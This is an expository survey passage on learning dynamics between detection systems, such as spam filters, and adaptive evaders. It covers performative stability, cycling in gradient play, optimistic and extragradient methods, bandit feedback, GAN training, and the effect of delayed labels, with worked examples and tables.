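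How far ρ must exceed 1 depends on the precision required. In the theorem by Anagnostides and colleagues, the excess is at most about 68 times the tolerance, so for a tolerance of 0.001 the hard cases have ρ no higher than about 1.07. They also cite a 2025 result by Diakonikolas that gives an efficient method when the excess is no larger than roughly the tolerance itself, so the boundary between easy and hard cases is narrow.

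They also prove that any method that learns about the response only by retraining needs exponentially many retrainings in the worst case. A heavier penalty would bring ρ below 1, but they warn that it may remove the equilibria worth finding. These worst-case results concern detectors with many parameters. For the single score with *b* = 1.5, finding the stable value took two retrainings, although ρ was well above 1.

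### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid both the hardness and the missing stable points by allowing a mixture of detectors. They call a mixture stable if no single detector would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that an operator can obtain an approximately stable mixture by running any deterministic low-regret method for *T* rounds and then picking at random among the *T* detectors it deployed. On average over the items that arrive, this mixture is stable to within regret/*T*. The result requires a bounded loss but doesn't limit how strongly or abruptly evaders react.

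The proof is short because the two ideas are closely related. In round *t*, the items come from D(θₜ), and regret measures how much better the best fixed detector would have done on those same items. Picking one of the *T* rounds at random is the same as drawing a detector from the mixture and then an item from the distribution it induces. Low regret therefore means that no fixed detector beats the mixture by much on this data. The remaining step is to show that random variation in the items averages out.

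Training on all past data is a low-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. For scores between 0 and 1 with squared loss, Farina and Perdomo's bound becomes (ln *T* + 1)/*T*, or about 0.095 after 52 rounds. The same kind of training had regret of *T*/2 in the two-channel game, because one more item could flip the detector from one channel to the other. With squared loss, one more item changes an average of *t* outcomes by at most about 1/*t*. Evaders can still predict the next score, but they gain little from doing so.

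A stable mixture need not exist if the loss isn't convex. In Farina and Perdomo's definition, evaders react to the detector the operator draws, not to the mixture. If the two-channel operator draws a channel to watch and the evader sees which one, every item gets through. But one of the fixed rules, "watch A" or "watch B", would have caught at least half of those items, so no mixture of the two is stable. If the draw stays hidden, the detector is the probability of watching A. The expected loss is linear in that probability, so the theorem applies.

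The theorem extends to several operators whose detectors affect the same evaders. According to Farina and Perdomo, earlier convergence results for this setting required the square root of the sum of the squared ρ values to be below 1. Four mail providers with ρ = 0.5 each would not meet this condition. But if each provider keeps its regret low, the joint record of their detectors is stable for any number of providers. A similar result covers evaders who remember earlier detectors, but it applies only to the sequence of detectors that the operator actually deployed.

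An ordinary low-regret method may need about 1/τ² deployments to reach a tolerance τ. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce this to about *d* log(1/τ) for a detector with *d* parameters. After each deployment, their method uses the average gradient to discard part of the parameter space. When little space remains, it calculates how to weight the detectors it has tried. For 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, it needs roughly 140 deployments instead of a million, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They prove that no method can do much better at high precision. For a network with a million parameters, the method would still need far too many deployments to be practical.

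The same paper shows that the operator can replace the mixture with a single detector when the older theory applies. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss meets the usual conditions, averaging the parameters of all the detectors in the mixture that this method finds produces a detector that is stable to the same tolerance. This works even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can alternate forever.

### Stable detectors that detect badly

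The main objection to this line of work is that a stable detector may be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they provoke never contradict them. The operator incurs the deployed loss, which is the average loss of θ on D(θ). The detector that minimises this loss is called performatively optimal, and it corresponds to the choice of a Stackelberg leader who anticipates the evaders' reply.

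In the earlier image spam example, the harsher filter setting, which drives spammers to send images, is stable because the milder setting doesn't catch those images either. Retraining can even move an operator from the milder setting to the harsher one, if the harsher one would catch more of the text spam now arriving.

The difference between stability and optimality matches the earlier distinction between ordinary regret and policy regret. To test stability, all detectors are compared on the data that results from deploying the current one, whereas to test optimality, each detector is compared on the data that would result from deploying it.

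Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that retraining can converge to the detector with the highest loss after deployment. In a one-parameter version of their example, the data sit at *z* = 0.75θ and the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2, so ρ = 0.75. Retraining sets θ_next = 0.75θ, which shrinks to the unique stable detector at 0. But once the data respond to the deployed detector, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each retraining therefore lowers the loss on the current data but raises it after the new detector is deployed. The same happens for any ρ between 1/2 and 1, and widening the range of allowed parameters can make the gap between the stable detector's loss and the lowest achievable loss arbitrarily large.

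In that example, the data move in the detector's favour, and retraining loses that advantage. Evaders usually move the data against the detector. If the data sat at *z* = −0.75θ instead, the deployed loss would be 1.25θ², and the stable detector at 0 would be the best one. The image spam example shows that evasion can also produce a bad stable detector, but there it happens because evaders switch abruptly to something that no candidate detector can read.

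Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated and stable and still have the highest possible loss once deployed. For example, suppose that among messages matching a pattern, the malicious share always ends up equal to the score the detector gives that pattern. A score of 1/2 is then exactly right but doesn't help tell the messages apart. A score of 0 or 1 would also be exactly right, and would classify every message correctly.

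In milder cases, stable detectors are close to the best possible ones. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are never more than 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when an item moves by one unit. In the linear example with *b* = 0.5, the stable score of 2/3 has a deployed loss of 0.222, compared with 0.219 for the best possible score of 0.625. The bound is useful only if *L* is small, and in Miller and colleagues' example the bound is too large to exclude any detector.

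An operator can check stability by retraining once on current data and seeing whether the detector changes. Checking optimality is much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, because optimality depends on how evaders would react to detectors that the operator hasn't deployed. Miller and colleagues prove that the deployed loss is convex if ρ is at most 1/2 and the response meets a further condition. This condition holds, for instance, when the data shift linearly with θ and the loss is convex in the data. When the deployed loss is convex, the operator can find the optimum by deploying slightly different detectors and moving toward the better ones. Miller and colleagues also propose a faster method, which is to estimate the response from trial deployments and choose the best detector for that estimate. With both methods, some trial detectors will do worse than the current one, and real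 evaders will exploit them during the trial.

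## Theorems on both sides learning in small steps

In the experiment by Balcan and colleagues, alternating retraining did far less damage when the designer took only one gradient step between attacks. An operator might therefore try to avoid cycling by adjusting the detector a little after each round instead of refitting it completely. If evaders also change gradually, the abrupt swings disappear, but in the simplest zero-sum games a smooth rotation replaces them. Whether the rotation grows, persists or dies out depends on how both sides take their steps.

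### Gradient play in the two-channel game

Suppose the evader uses channel A with probability 1/2 + *x*, and the detector watches A with probability 1/2 + *y*. The detector then catches an item with probability

(1/2 + *x*)(1/2 + *y*) + (1/2 − *x*)(1/2 − *y*) = 1/2 + 2*xy*.

Dropping the constants leaves the payoff *xy*, which the detector tries to raise and the evader tries to lower. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0.

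In gradient play, each side moves its own number in whichever direction helps it, at a speed proportional to the slope of the payoff. In continuous time, *x* changes at the rate −*y* and *y* at the rate *x*. If the evader starts out favouring A, the detector begins to watch A more, and the evader drifts towards B. By the time the evader is back to an even mix, the detector's preference for A is at its strongest, so the evader continues past the even mix and favours B. The detector then follows it towards B, and the process repeats with A and B swapped.

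The squared distance from equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², changes at the rate −2*xy* + 2*xy* = 0, so play moves in a circle. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that the same equations describe a mass on a spring, which moves fastest as it passes through its resting point.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

Real updates happen one at a time. If both sides move at once with step size η, the new values are *x* − η*y* and *y* + η*x*, and the squared distance becomes

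(*x* − η*y*)² + (*y* + η*x*)² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²).

Each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step but about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain that a discrete step follows the tangent to the circle and so ends outside it. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. One lap adds about 37% to the distance with η = 0.1 and about 3% with η = 0.01.

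Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the spiral ends when the evader always uses one channel or the detector always watches one. With η = 0.1, a starting distance of 0.004 is enough to reach that limit within about 1,000 steps. Play then keeps returning to the limits, much as in the four-move cycle.

The result changes if the two sides take turns, as they do in the retraining loop. The evader moves to *x* − η*y*, and the detector responds to this new value instead of the old one. The quantity *x*² + *y*² − η*xy* then stays constant, so for any η below 2, play stays on an ellipse and never spirals or settles. With η = 0.1 and a starting point at *x* = 1, *y* = 0, the distance from the origin stays between 0.98 and 1.03.

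Bailey and colleagues also prove that a player who takes alternating gradient steps has bounded total regret, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does. They score each of the opponent's moves twice, against the player's old strategy and then against the updated one. The earlier √*T* bounds are weaker because they use only the first score. Double scoring suits a detector that faces the same evasion before and after retraining, although the theorem lets strategies be any numbers, not just probabilities.

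### The smallest detector-generator pair

The same game appears in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces fake items and a detector, usually called the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The Dirac-GAN example in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces this game to one number on each side. All real items are at 0, the generator puts all its items at *x*, and the detector gives an item at position *z* the suspicion score *yz*, so generated items score *xy*. With the usual loss function, the payoff is a curved function of *xy* with slope 1/2 at the equilibrium, so play near the equilibrium behaves like the two-channel game with half the step size.

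If the generator's items are to the right of 0, the detector learns a positive slope, which pushes them left. They arrive at 0 just when the slope is steepest, so they overshoot. If the generator starts exactly on the real data, training doesn't flatten the detector's slope, because the slope doesn't affect the detector's loss there. The generator then follows the slope away from the real data.

Training the detector more doesn't solve this. Mescheder and colleagues show that if the detector takes *n* steps for each of the generator's, the rotation is as fast as it would be if both used a step size √*n* times larger. If that equivalent step size is too large, play becomes unstable.

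### Recurrence in larger games

The rotation also occurs in games with more moves. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study follow-the-regularized-leader, a method in which each side picks the mix of moves with the highest total past payoff, minus a penalty for extreme mixes. One penalty gives multiplicative weights, another gives a form of gradient play, and the two sides may use different penalties. They prove that play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. The proof assumes continuous time and a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both sides use all their moves.

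The proof has three steps.

1. Each side's scores change at a rate that depends only on the other side's mix. A cloud of starting points may therefore stretch and bend as play proceeds, but its volume stays the same.
2. A measure of distance from equilibrium stays constant. For *xy* it is the squared distance, and for multiplicative weights it is a sum of relative entropies. This keeps the differences between scores bounded.
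3. A cloud of constant volume in a bounded region must eventually overlap its earlier positions. Henri Poincaré used this argument in 1890 to show that almost every path in such a system returns near its start.

Recurrence means that play returns close to an earlier state rather than repeating it exactly, and the return can take a long time. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) simulated 64 players in a network of small games, and the starting pattern roughly reappeared after 6,226 time steps. An operator who saw only a few dozen rounds of such play could not tell that it was cycling.

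If no equilibrium uses every move, the moves that appear in no equilibrium die out and play keeps shifting among the rest. Play is certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomisation. The two-channel game meets this condition when using channel B costs the evader more than 1. That game isn't zero-sum, but adding the evader's cost to the detector's payoff makes it zero-sum without changing which channel the detector prefers.

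### Why the averages converge

The update rule explains how averages can settle while play keeps moving. Each gradient step changes *x* by −η*y*, so adding up *T* steps gives

average of *y* = (*x*₀ − *x*_T)/(η*T*).

With alternating steps, *x* stays bounded, so the average of *y* shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. In the example with η = 0.1, the average is at most about 0.02 after 1,000 steps, although *y* still swings between about −1 and 1. With simultaneous steps and no limits on the strategies, *x*_T grows so fast that the average of *y* after 1,000 steps is about −0.93.

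*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves the 1/*T* rate for games in which the players choose probabilities over their moves, if some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability and the step size is small enough. In the two-channel game, any step size up to 1/2 is small enough.

In continuous time, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that each side's average regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time *t*. For multiplicative weights with two moves, the constant is ln 2, about 0.69. The two average regrets add up to the gap of the average strategies, the measure used earlier for fictitious play, so the gap is at most 1.4/*t*.

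However, average play can fail to converge to the equilibrium if the stakes vary over time. Fiez and colleagues prove this for games whose payoffs change periodically, for example as a market grows and shrinks with the seasons, while the equilibrium stays fixed. They also prove that play is still recurrent. In the *xy* game, lower stakes slow both sides down without changing the circle. If play completes exactly one lap a year and slows every summer, it spends extra time around the same point each year, which biases the average towards that point. The average payoff still converges to the average value of the game.

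### Anticipating the other side

Gradient steps overshoot because each side responds to the other's current position and ignores the other's next move. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, corrects this with a trial step. Both sides work out where a normal step would take them, measure the slopes there, and use those slopes to step from their original positions. In the *xy* game, each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η below 1. With η = 0.1, the distance falls about 145-fold in 1,000 steps, the same factor by which simultaneous steps increase it.

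A detector operator would need to know how evaders would respond to the trial detector, which requires either a simulation or an extra deployment. Optimistic gradient steps avoid this by extrapolating from the last two rounds. The detector's rule becomes

*yₜ₊₁* = *yₜ* + η(2*xₜ* − *xₜ₋₁*).

If the evader's use of channel A rose from 40% to 45%, the detector prepares for 50%.

Most theorems on these methods assume that both sides use them, but an operator controls only the detector. In the *xy* game, only one side needs to anticipate if the two sides take turns. The table shows how the distance from equilibrium has changed after 1,000 steps with η = 0.1.

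| Who extrapolates | Both sides move at once | The sides take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | grows 145-fold | stays within 3% |
| Detector only | grows about 5% | shrinks about 150-fold |
| Both | shrinks about 160-fold | shrinks about 23,000-fold |

The calculation in the middle row assumes that the evader takes plain gradient steps of the same size, so it doesn't cover evaders who notice the extrapolation and exploit it.

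Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) report in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that, for finite zero-sum games in general, the average strategies of optimistic gradient play have a gap of order 1/*T*. The strategies in use have a gap of order 1/√*T*, with a constant that depends only on the number of moves and the size of the payoffs. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…* that more recent methods achieve 1/*T* for the strategies in use as well. All these results assume that each side learns after every round how well each of its moves would have done.

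### Costs that curve the payoff

Rotation also dies out if extreme strategies are costly enough. Suppose each side pays a cost that grows with the square of its distance from zero, so that the payoff is

*xy* + (μ/2)*x*² − (μ/2)*y*².

A simultaneous step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ημ)² + η². This is below 1, and play converges, whenever

η < 2μ/(1 + μ²).

With μ = 0.1, the limit on η is about 0.198, and 1,000 steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance to equilibrium by a factor of 145. With μ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, and the same 1,000 steps increase the distance by a factor of 54. An extragradient step without costs has exactly the same effect as an ordinary step with μ = η, so anticipation works like adding a cost.

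Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, prove a general version for payoffs that are curved on both sides. The step size must be below 2μ/(μ*L* + *L*ₓ²), where μ and *L* are the least and greatest curvature in a player's own strategy and *L*ₓ measures how strongly one side's strategy affects the slope of the other's payoff. Larger steps are therefore safe only if this curvature is strong compared with the interaction between the two sides.

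A flat charge of 0.5 for each item sent through channel B doesn't damp the rotation, because the total rises linearly and so has no curvature. It only moves the centre of the rotation to the new equilibrium. Damping requires a cost that rises at an increasing rate, as it might if each further change to a scam message reduced its persuasiveness more than the last.

An operator can also create curvature without the evader's cooperation. Mescheder and colleagues add a penalty (γ/2)*y*² on the detector's slope in the Dirac-GAN and show that training then converges near the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. In the *xy* game with γ below 2, simultaneous steps converge if the step size η is below γ. Adding random noise to the real and generated items works similarly, because a steep score then produces errors on items that the noise has moved. Neither the slope penalty nor the noise moves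 the equilibrium in the Dirac-GAN. In other games, a penalty can move it, and the loop then settles at a slightly different point.

### Forgetting old rounds

Optimistic multiplicative weights also converges in zero-sum games, but it can take arbitrarily long, as Cai and colleagues show with a game that has two moves per side. Each entry in the table is the detector's loss, meaning the share of items that get through. The rows are labeled with detector names, and δ is a small positive number.

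| | Evasion 1 | Evasion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Specialist | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium with δ = 0.01, the operator uses the generalist about 99% of the time and the evader uses evasion 1 about 49.5% of the time. Both sides start with even mixes, and play then goes through three stages.

1. Evasion 2 does better against the even mix, so the evader moves towards it. The specialist misses evasion 2 completely, so the detector moves almost entirely to the generalist.
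2. Against the generalist, evasion 1 is better for the evader, but by at most δ per round. The evader therefore needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to return to its equilibrium mix, and in all that time the generalist's lead over the specialist keeps growing.
3. Once the evader uses evasion 1 more often than at equilibrium, the specialist becomes the better detector. But the operator's algorithm has to work off the generalist's accumulated lead first, which takes on the order of 1/δ further rounds. The evader meanwhile overshoots the equilibrium by a wide margin.

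The gap is therefore still larger than a fixed constant after about 1/δ rounds, and play begins another, smaller loop. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, no bound that depends only on the number of moves and the size of the payoffs can guarantee convergence by a given round. In one simulation by Cai and colleagues, the generalist's probability came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1, and they needed 1,000 digits of precision to follow play correctly.

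Optimistic gradient play avoids the stall because its updates depend only on recent strategies and losses, not on losses summed over all past rounds. Once the generalist's probability reaches 1, further wins can't raise it, so they don't build up a lead that the specialist must later overcome. When the specialist becomes better, the detector starts to move towards it almost at once.

Forgetting speeds up methods that already anticipate the other side, but it doesn't produce convergence on its own, since plain gradient steps have the same short memory and still spiral outward. This is consistent with experience in large games such as poker, where Cai and colleagues note that a forgetful version of regret matching performs much better in practice than the original, although the two have similar regret guarantees. Their theorem covers fixed step sizes, but they conjecture that shrinking steps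 would also stall.

### When old data helps

The case for forgetting seems to contradict the earlier results on accumulated data. In Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's model, keeping every past evasion stopped the flipping and produced a detector with a guarantee. Fictitious play also uses the full record, and its averages converge.

The results are compatible because they apply to different cases. A full record helps if one detector can handle all the old evasions together, as in the three-feature example, or if the operator deploys the average, for instance by drawing a past detector at random for each item. The stall occurs when the operator deploys only the latest mix and has to keep it near an equilibrium. Optimistic multiplicative weights has better regret guarantees than optimistic gradient play when there are many moves, but it can be much slower to bring the strategies in use to equilibrium.

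Liu and colleagues give an example in which the equilibrium moves. One player's best strategy is 1 for the first half of the game and −1 for the second half. Follow-the-leader ends at 0 because it weights both halves equally. Its regret still grows only logarithmically, because 0 is close to the best single strategy for the whole game.

They propose a measure that gives older gaps less weight, multiplying each round's gap by a fixed factor for every round that has passed since. With a factor of 0.9, a round from 22 rounds ago counts about a tenth as much as the current one. If this measure goes to zero, the strategies in use must be approaching the current equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that it does for gradient steps under their curvature condition, provided the equilibrium moves less and less over time.

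An operator can therefore store old evasions and test new detectors against them without giving them full weight in every update. But the guarantee of Li and colleagues no longer applies if the old evasions are discounted in training.

### When each side sees only pass or fail

Evaders often learn only whether an item got through, and operators may learn only whether the detector they used made a mistake. Researchers call this bandit feedback. It is much less informative than the feedback in the previous theorems, because neither side finds out how its other moves would have done.

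Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Harder Path* that, under these conditions, making the strategies in use converge is harder than making their averages converge. Hait and colleagues state the best possible rates for both, which the table gives without constants or logarithmic factors.

| What converges | Gap after *T* rounds | Increase in rounds to cut the gap tenfold |
|---|---|---|
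| Average strategies | *T*^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Strategies in use, in expectation | *T*^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| Strategies in use, with high probability | *T*^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |

The reason is that an opponent at equilibrium reveals no information. Fiegel and colleagues use the following game, whose entries are again the share of items that get through. The operator doesn't know whether ε is positive or negative.

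| | Evasion 1 | Evasion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Detector 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The evader's equilibrium strategy is an even mix whether ε is 0.05 or −0.05, but the operator should use detector 1 about 59% of the time in the first case and about 43% in the second. Against an even mix, each detector misses exactly half of the items whatever ε is, so the operator can't learn which case applies.

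If the evader departs from the even mix by *d*, ε changes detector 1's miss rate by 2*d*ε. Detecting a difference of that size takes on the order of 1/(*d*ε)² rounds. If *d* stays large, this is about 1/ε², so after *T* rounds the operator can detect an ε of about *T*^(−1/2). But if the evader's strategy must also converge, *d* has to shrink along with ε. The number of rounds then grows like 1/ε⁴, which gives the *T*^(−1/4) rate. A guarantee in expectation allows the evader to make large departures in about a fraction ε of rounds. Detection then takes about 1/ε³ rounds, which gives *T*^(−1/3).

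Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, obtain the *T*^(−1/4) rate for strategies chosen from a continuous range. Their players see the exact payoff of the strategy they used, not the result of one random draw. For an operator, this is closer to seeing the detector's overall catch rate for a round than to seeing a single complaint.

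The disadvantage disappears when both sides observe each other's moves as well as the result. Hait and colleagues prove that the strategies in use can then converge at the *T*^(−1/2) rate with high probability. Their algorithm changes its strategy only when the number of rounds doubles, which happens about 12 times in 3,650 rounds. In practice, usually only the operator has this information, since it can inspect the items it receives, while an evader rarely sees which detector judged them.

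These convergence theorems also require both sides to follow the prescribed algorithm. In one method by Fiegel and colleagues, the two sides share a random number so that they explore in the same rounds, which real opponents would have no reason to do. Regret bounds are weaker, but they hold whatever the evader does.

### What fails for neural networks

The positive results so far apply to payoffs that are convex in the evader's strategy and concave in the detector's. With such payoffs, a side that can't improve by a small change can't improve by a large one either. The payoff *xy* qualifies, as does the payoff of any finite game in which each side chooses probabilities over its actions. When the strategies are the parameters of neural networks, the payoff generally doesn't qualify, so these theorems don't guarantee recurrence, low regret for gradient steps, or convergence of optimistic and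 extragradient steps.

Averaging also fails because averaging the parameters of two networks can produce a network that behaves like neither, whereas the average of two probability mixes is another mix with the average payoff. Fiegel and colleagues cite the difficulty of averaging networks as one reason for studying the strategies in use. An operator could still store the old networks and draw one at random for each item.

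The examples of failure do carry over, since a general theorem about networks would have to cover cases as simple as the Dirac-GAN. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier shown that plain GAN training converges near an equilibrium if the real and generated items are spread smoothly over the whole feature space. In the Dirac-GAN, the items sit at single points. Mescheder and colleagues argue that images are closer to the Dirac-GAN case, because realistic images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images.

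For general networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove convergence when training penalises the detector's slope on either the real or the generated items. The steps must be small, the generator must be able to reproduce the real data exactly, and training must start close enough to an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't establish how close that is, or whether training from a random start will get there.

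Theorems on finite games still apply if the operator trains a fixed set of networks and learns only the probability of using each one, because the payoff is linear in those probabilities however complicated the networks are. But convergence then means reaching an equilibrium among the networks in the set, and evaders may find items that all of them miss.

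## Theorems on late labels

Most of the theorems so far assume that the operator learns an item's label before the next round. Late labels increase the regret an operator has to allow for, and they can cause oscillation in a loop that would otherwise settle.

### Taking turns between copies

Suppose the label of an item sent in round *t* arrives at the end of round *t* + *d*, so that *d* = 0 is the case treated so far. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, showed that the best method for the worst case is to run *d* + 1 separate copies of a low-regret algorithm in rotation. With daily rounds and a 30-day delay, the first copy chooses the detector on days 1, 32, 63 and so on. The label from day 1 has arrived by day 32, so each copy has the labels from its earlier rounds when it chooses again.

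Each copy handles *T*/(*d* + 1) rounds. If the algorithm's regret over *J* rounds is at most *C*√*J*, the total is at most

(*d* + 1) × *C*√(*T*/(*d* + 1)) = *C*√((*d* + 1)*T*).

A delay of *d* days therefore multiplies the bound by √(*d* + 1), or about 5.6 for a 30-day delay. The table applies the 1997 Hedge bound to the two-channel game. Its last two columns show how many more misses the bound allows than the best fixed rule makes.

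| Label delay | Copies | Over 365 rounds | Over 3,650 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 23 | 72 |
| 7 rounds | 8 | 69 | 207 |
| 30 rounds | 31 | 147 | 418 |

The best fixed rule misses at most 182 items in a year. With a 30-day delay, the guarantee therefore allows up to 329 misses out of 365, compared with 205 when labels are immediate.

An evader can force a loss of this order by tossing a coin to choose a channel and using that channel for 31 days before tossing again. The operator sees no labels from a 31-day block until the block ends, so it catches half of the items on average. Over 3,650 rounds there are about 118 blocks, and by chance one channel will typically be used enough more than the other that its fixed rule catches about 134 more items than the operator. With a new toss every day, the figure would be about 24. A real campaign that runs for a month and then changes puts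 the operator in a similar position.

Delay does much less harm if the data come from a stable source. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay then adds to regret instead of multiplying it. If one of two rules misses 10 percentage points more items than the other, each use of the worse rule adds 0.1 misses on average. A 30-round delay can cause at most about 30 more such uses, so it adds at most about 3 misses, however long the game lasts. Late labels therefore do the most harm when evaders keep changing what they send.

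The rotation is also wasteful on stable data, because each copy learns from only one day in 31.

### Irregular and missing labels

Joulani and colleagues extend the rotation to delays that vary. In each round the operator uses any copy that isn't waiting for a label, and starts a new copy if all are waiting. The number of copies is then one more than the largest number of labels outstanding at any time, and it replaces *d* + 1 in the bound. For random delays with a mean of 30 days, their formula allows for about 80 copies over 3,650 rounds, which gives a factor of about 9 instead of 5.6.

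The theorem assumes that label delays don't depend on what the operator does. Spam filtering can violate this assumption, because users complain mostly about delivered messages, while a wrongly blocked message may go unreviewed for much longer.

A single backlog can greatly loosen a bound that depends on the largest number of outstanding labels. Suppose labels arrive immediately for ten years except during one 100-day backlog, when they all arrive on the last day. The operator then needs 100 copies, and the bound is 10 times as large as without the backlog. In *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, Quanrud and Khashabi (2015) show that standard algorithms, without copies, have regret of order √*D*, where *D* is the number of rounds plus the sum of all the delays. The backlog raises *D* from 3,650 to 8,600, which multiplies this bound by only about 1.5.

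A rough calculation for gradient steps of size η explains the √*D*. Small steps make the detector slow to improve, which adds about 1/η to regret. Each label adds about η for every round it is late, because the detector moves about that far per round. The sum 1/η + η*D* is smallest when η = 1/√*D*, where it equals 2√*D*.

The operator can come close to this with copies by always picking the oldest free one. Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, prove that this rule loses at most a logarithmic factor, which lowers the multiplier for the backlog from 10 to about 3.6. They also prove that no way of assigning rounds to copies can avoid this factor in general.

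In the theorems, a label that never arrives counts as one that arrives after the last round, so its delay grows with the length of the game. If 1% of labels never arrive, *D* eventually grows with the square of *T*, and the √*D* bound no longer guarantees that regret per round goes to zero. Counting the unlabelled rounds separately gives a better limit. Each adds at most 1 to regret, so together they add at most 0.01 per round on average. This limit is low only if the share of missing labels is small, and that share may be large for scams that users don't recognise.

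Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied forecasters that predict the results of long computations when those results can arrive arbitrarily late. Even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero. The paper's algorithm eventually predicts as well as possible by evaluating forecasters only on sparse, independent subsets of their predictions, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

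In games, average play can approach equilibrium even when feedback delays are too long for low regret. *Online EXP3 Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Bistritz et al., 2019) proves this for delays that grow like *t* log *t*, where feedback from round 1,000 might arrive about 7,000 rounds later. The players use Exp3, which needs only the result of each player's own move.

### How delay creates oscillation

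Regret bounds show how much loss delay may add, but not whether the detector settles. The following example, with invented numbers, uses the earlier linear response model, in which a pattern with score θ has a malicious share of 1 − *b*θ. With *b* = 3, the stable score is 1/4, and full retraining diverges even if labels are immediate.

Suppose the operator is more cautious and moves the score only a quarter of the way towards the fit on the newest labelled data. If those labels describe messages from *d* rounds ago, the rule is

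θ_next = 0.75θ + 0.25 × (1 − 3 × (θ from *d* rounds ago)).

Writing *e* for the distance from the stable score gives

*e*_next = 0.75*e* − 0.75 × (*e* from *d* rounds ago).

The table starts from a score that has been one unit (0.05, for example) too high for several rounds. The last column shows the largest fraction of the way the operator could move each round before the loop stopped settling.

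| Delay | Successive errors | Behaviour | Limit on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | vanishes at once | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1, 0, −0.75, −0.56, 0.14, 0.53, 0.29, −0.18, … | spirals in | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 0, −0.75, −1.31, −0.98, −0.18, 0.85, 1.38, 1.17, 0.23, −0.86, −1.52, … | spirals out | 0.23 |

With a delay of two rounds, the score reaches the right value after one update, but the labels still describe messages sent when the score was too high. The operator therefore keeps lowering it. By the time the labels show that the score is too low, it has fallen much further, and the correction overshoots. Each full swing takes about eight rounds and is about 20% larger than the last. The swings continue indefinitely, but they eventually stop growing because the malicious share can't fall below zero.

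Smaller steps prevent this. With a delay of two rounds, moving a tenth of the way each time shrinks the error by about 20% per round. With a 30-round delay, however, the operator would have to move less than about 2.2% of the way each round and would be slow to respond to anything new.

The operator can also fix this by leaving each detector in place until its own labels arrive. If the operator updates every third round, a two-round delay does no harm, because the newest labels describe the current detector. The quarter step then removes the whole error in one update.

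### Delay when both sides learn

In that illustration, evaders respond to the current score at once and in a fixed way. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, study games in which both sides learn from late feedback. Their algorithm extends the optimistic steps of the previous section to late feedback. In the *xy* version of the two-channel game, the detector's rule is

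*yₜ₊₁* = *yₜ* + η(*xₜ₋ₘ* + *n*(*xₜ₋ₘ* − *xₜ₋ₘ₋₁*)),

where *m* is the delay and *n* is the weight on the latest observed change. The evader uses the same rule with the opposite sign. With *m* = 0 and *n* = 1, this is the standard optimistic step. In the earlier example, where the evader's use of channel A rose from 40% to 45%, a weight of 3 makes the detector prepare for 60% instead of 50%.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that for small steps, play follows a spiral whose distance from equilibrium changes each round by a factor of about

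exp((*m* − *n* + 1/2)η²).

Each round of delay moves play outwards, and one unit of prediction weight offsets that movement. The extra 1/2 is the outward drift of simultaneous steps without delay or prediction. The table shows the change in distance over 1,000 rounds with η = 0.1.

| Delay | Prediction weight | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | grows 145-fold |
| 0 | 1 | shrinks about 160-fold |
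| 1 | 1 | grows nearly 200-fold |
| 1 | 2 | shrinks about 160-fold |

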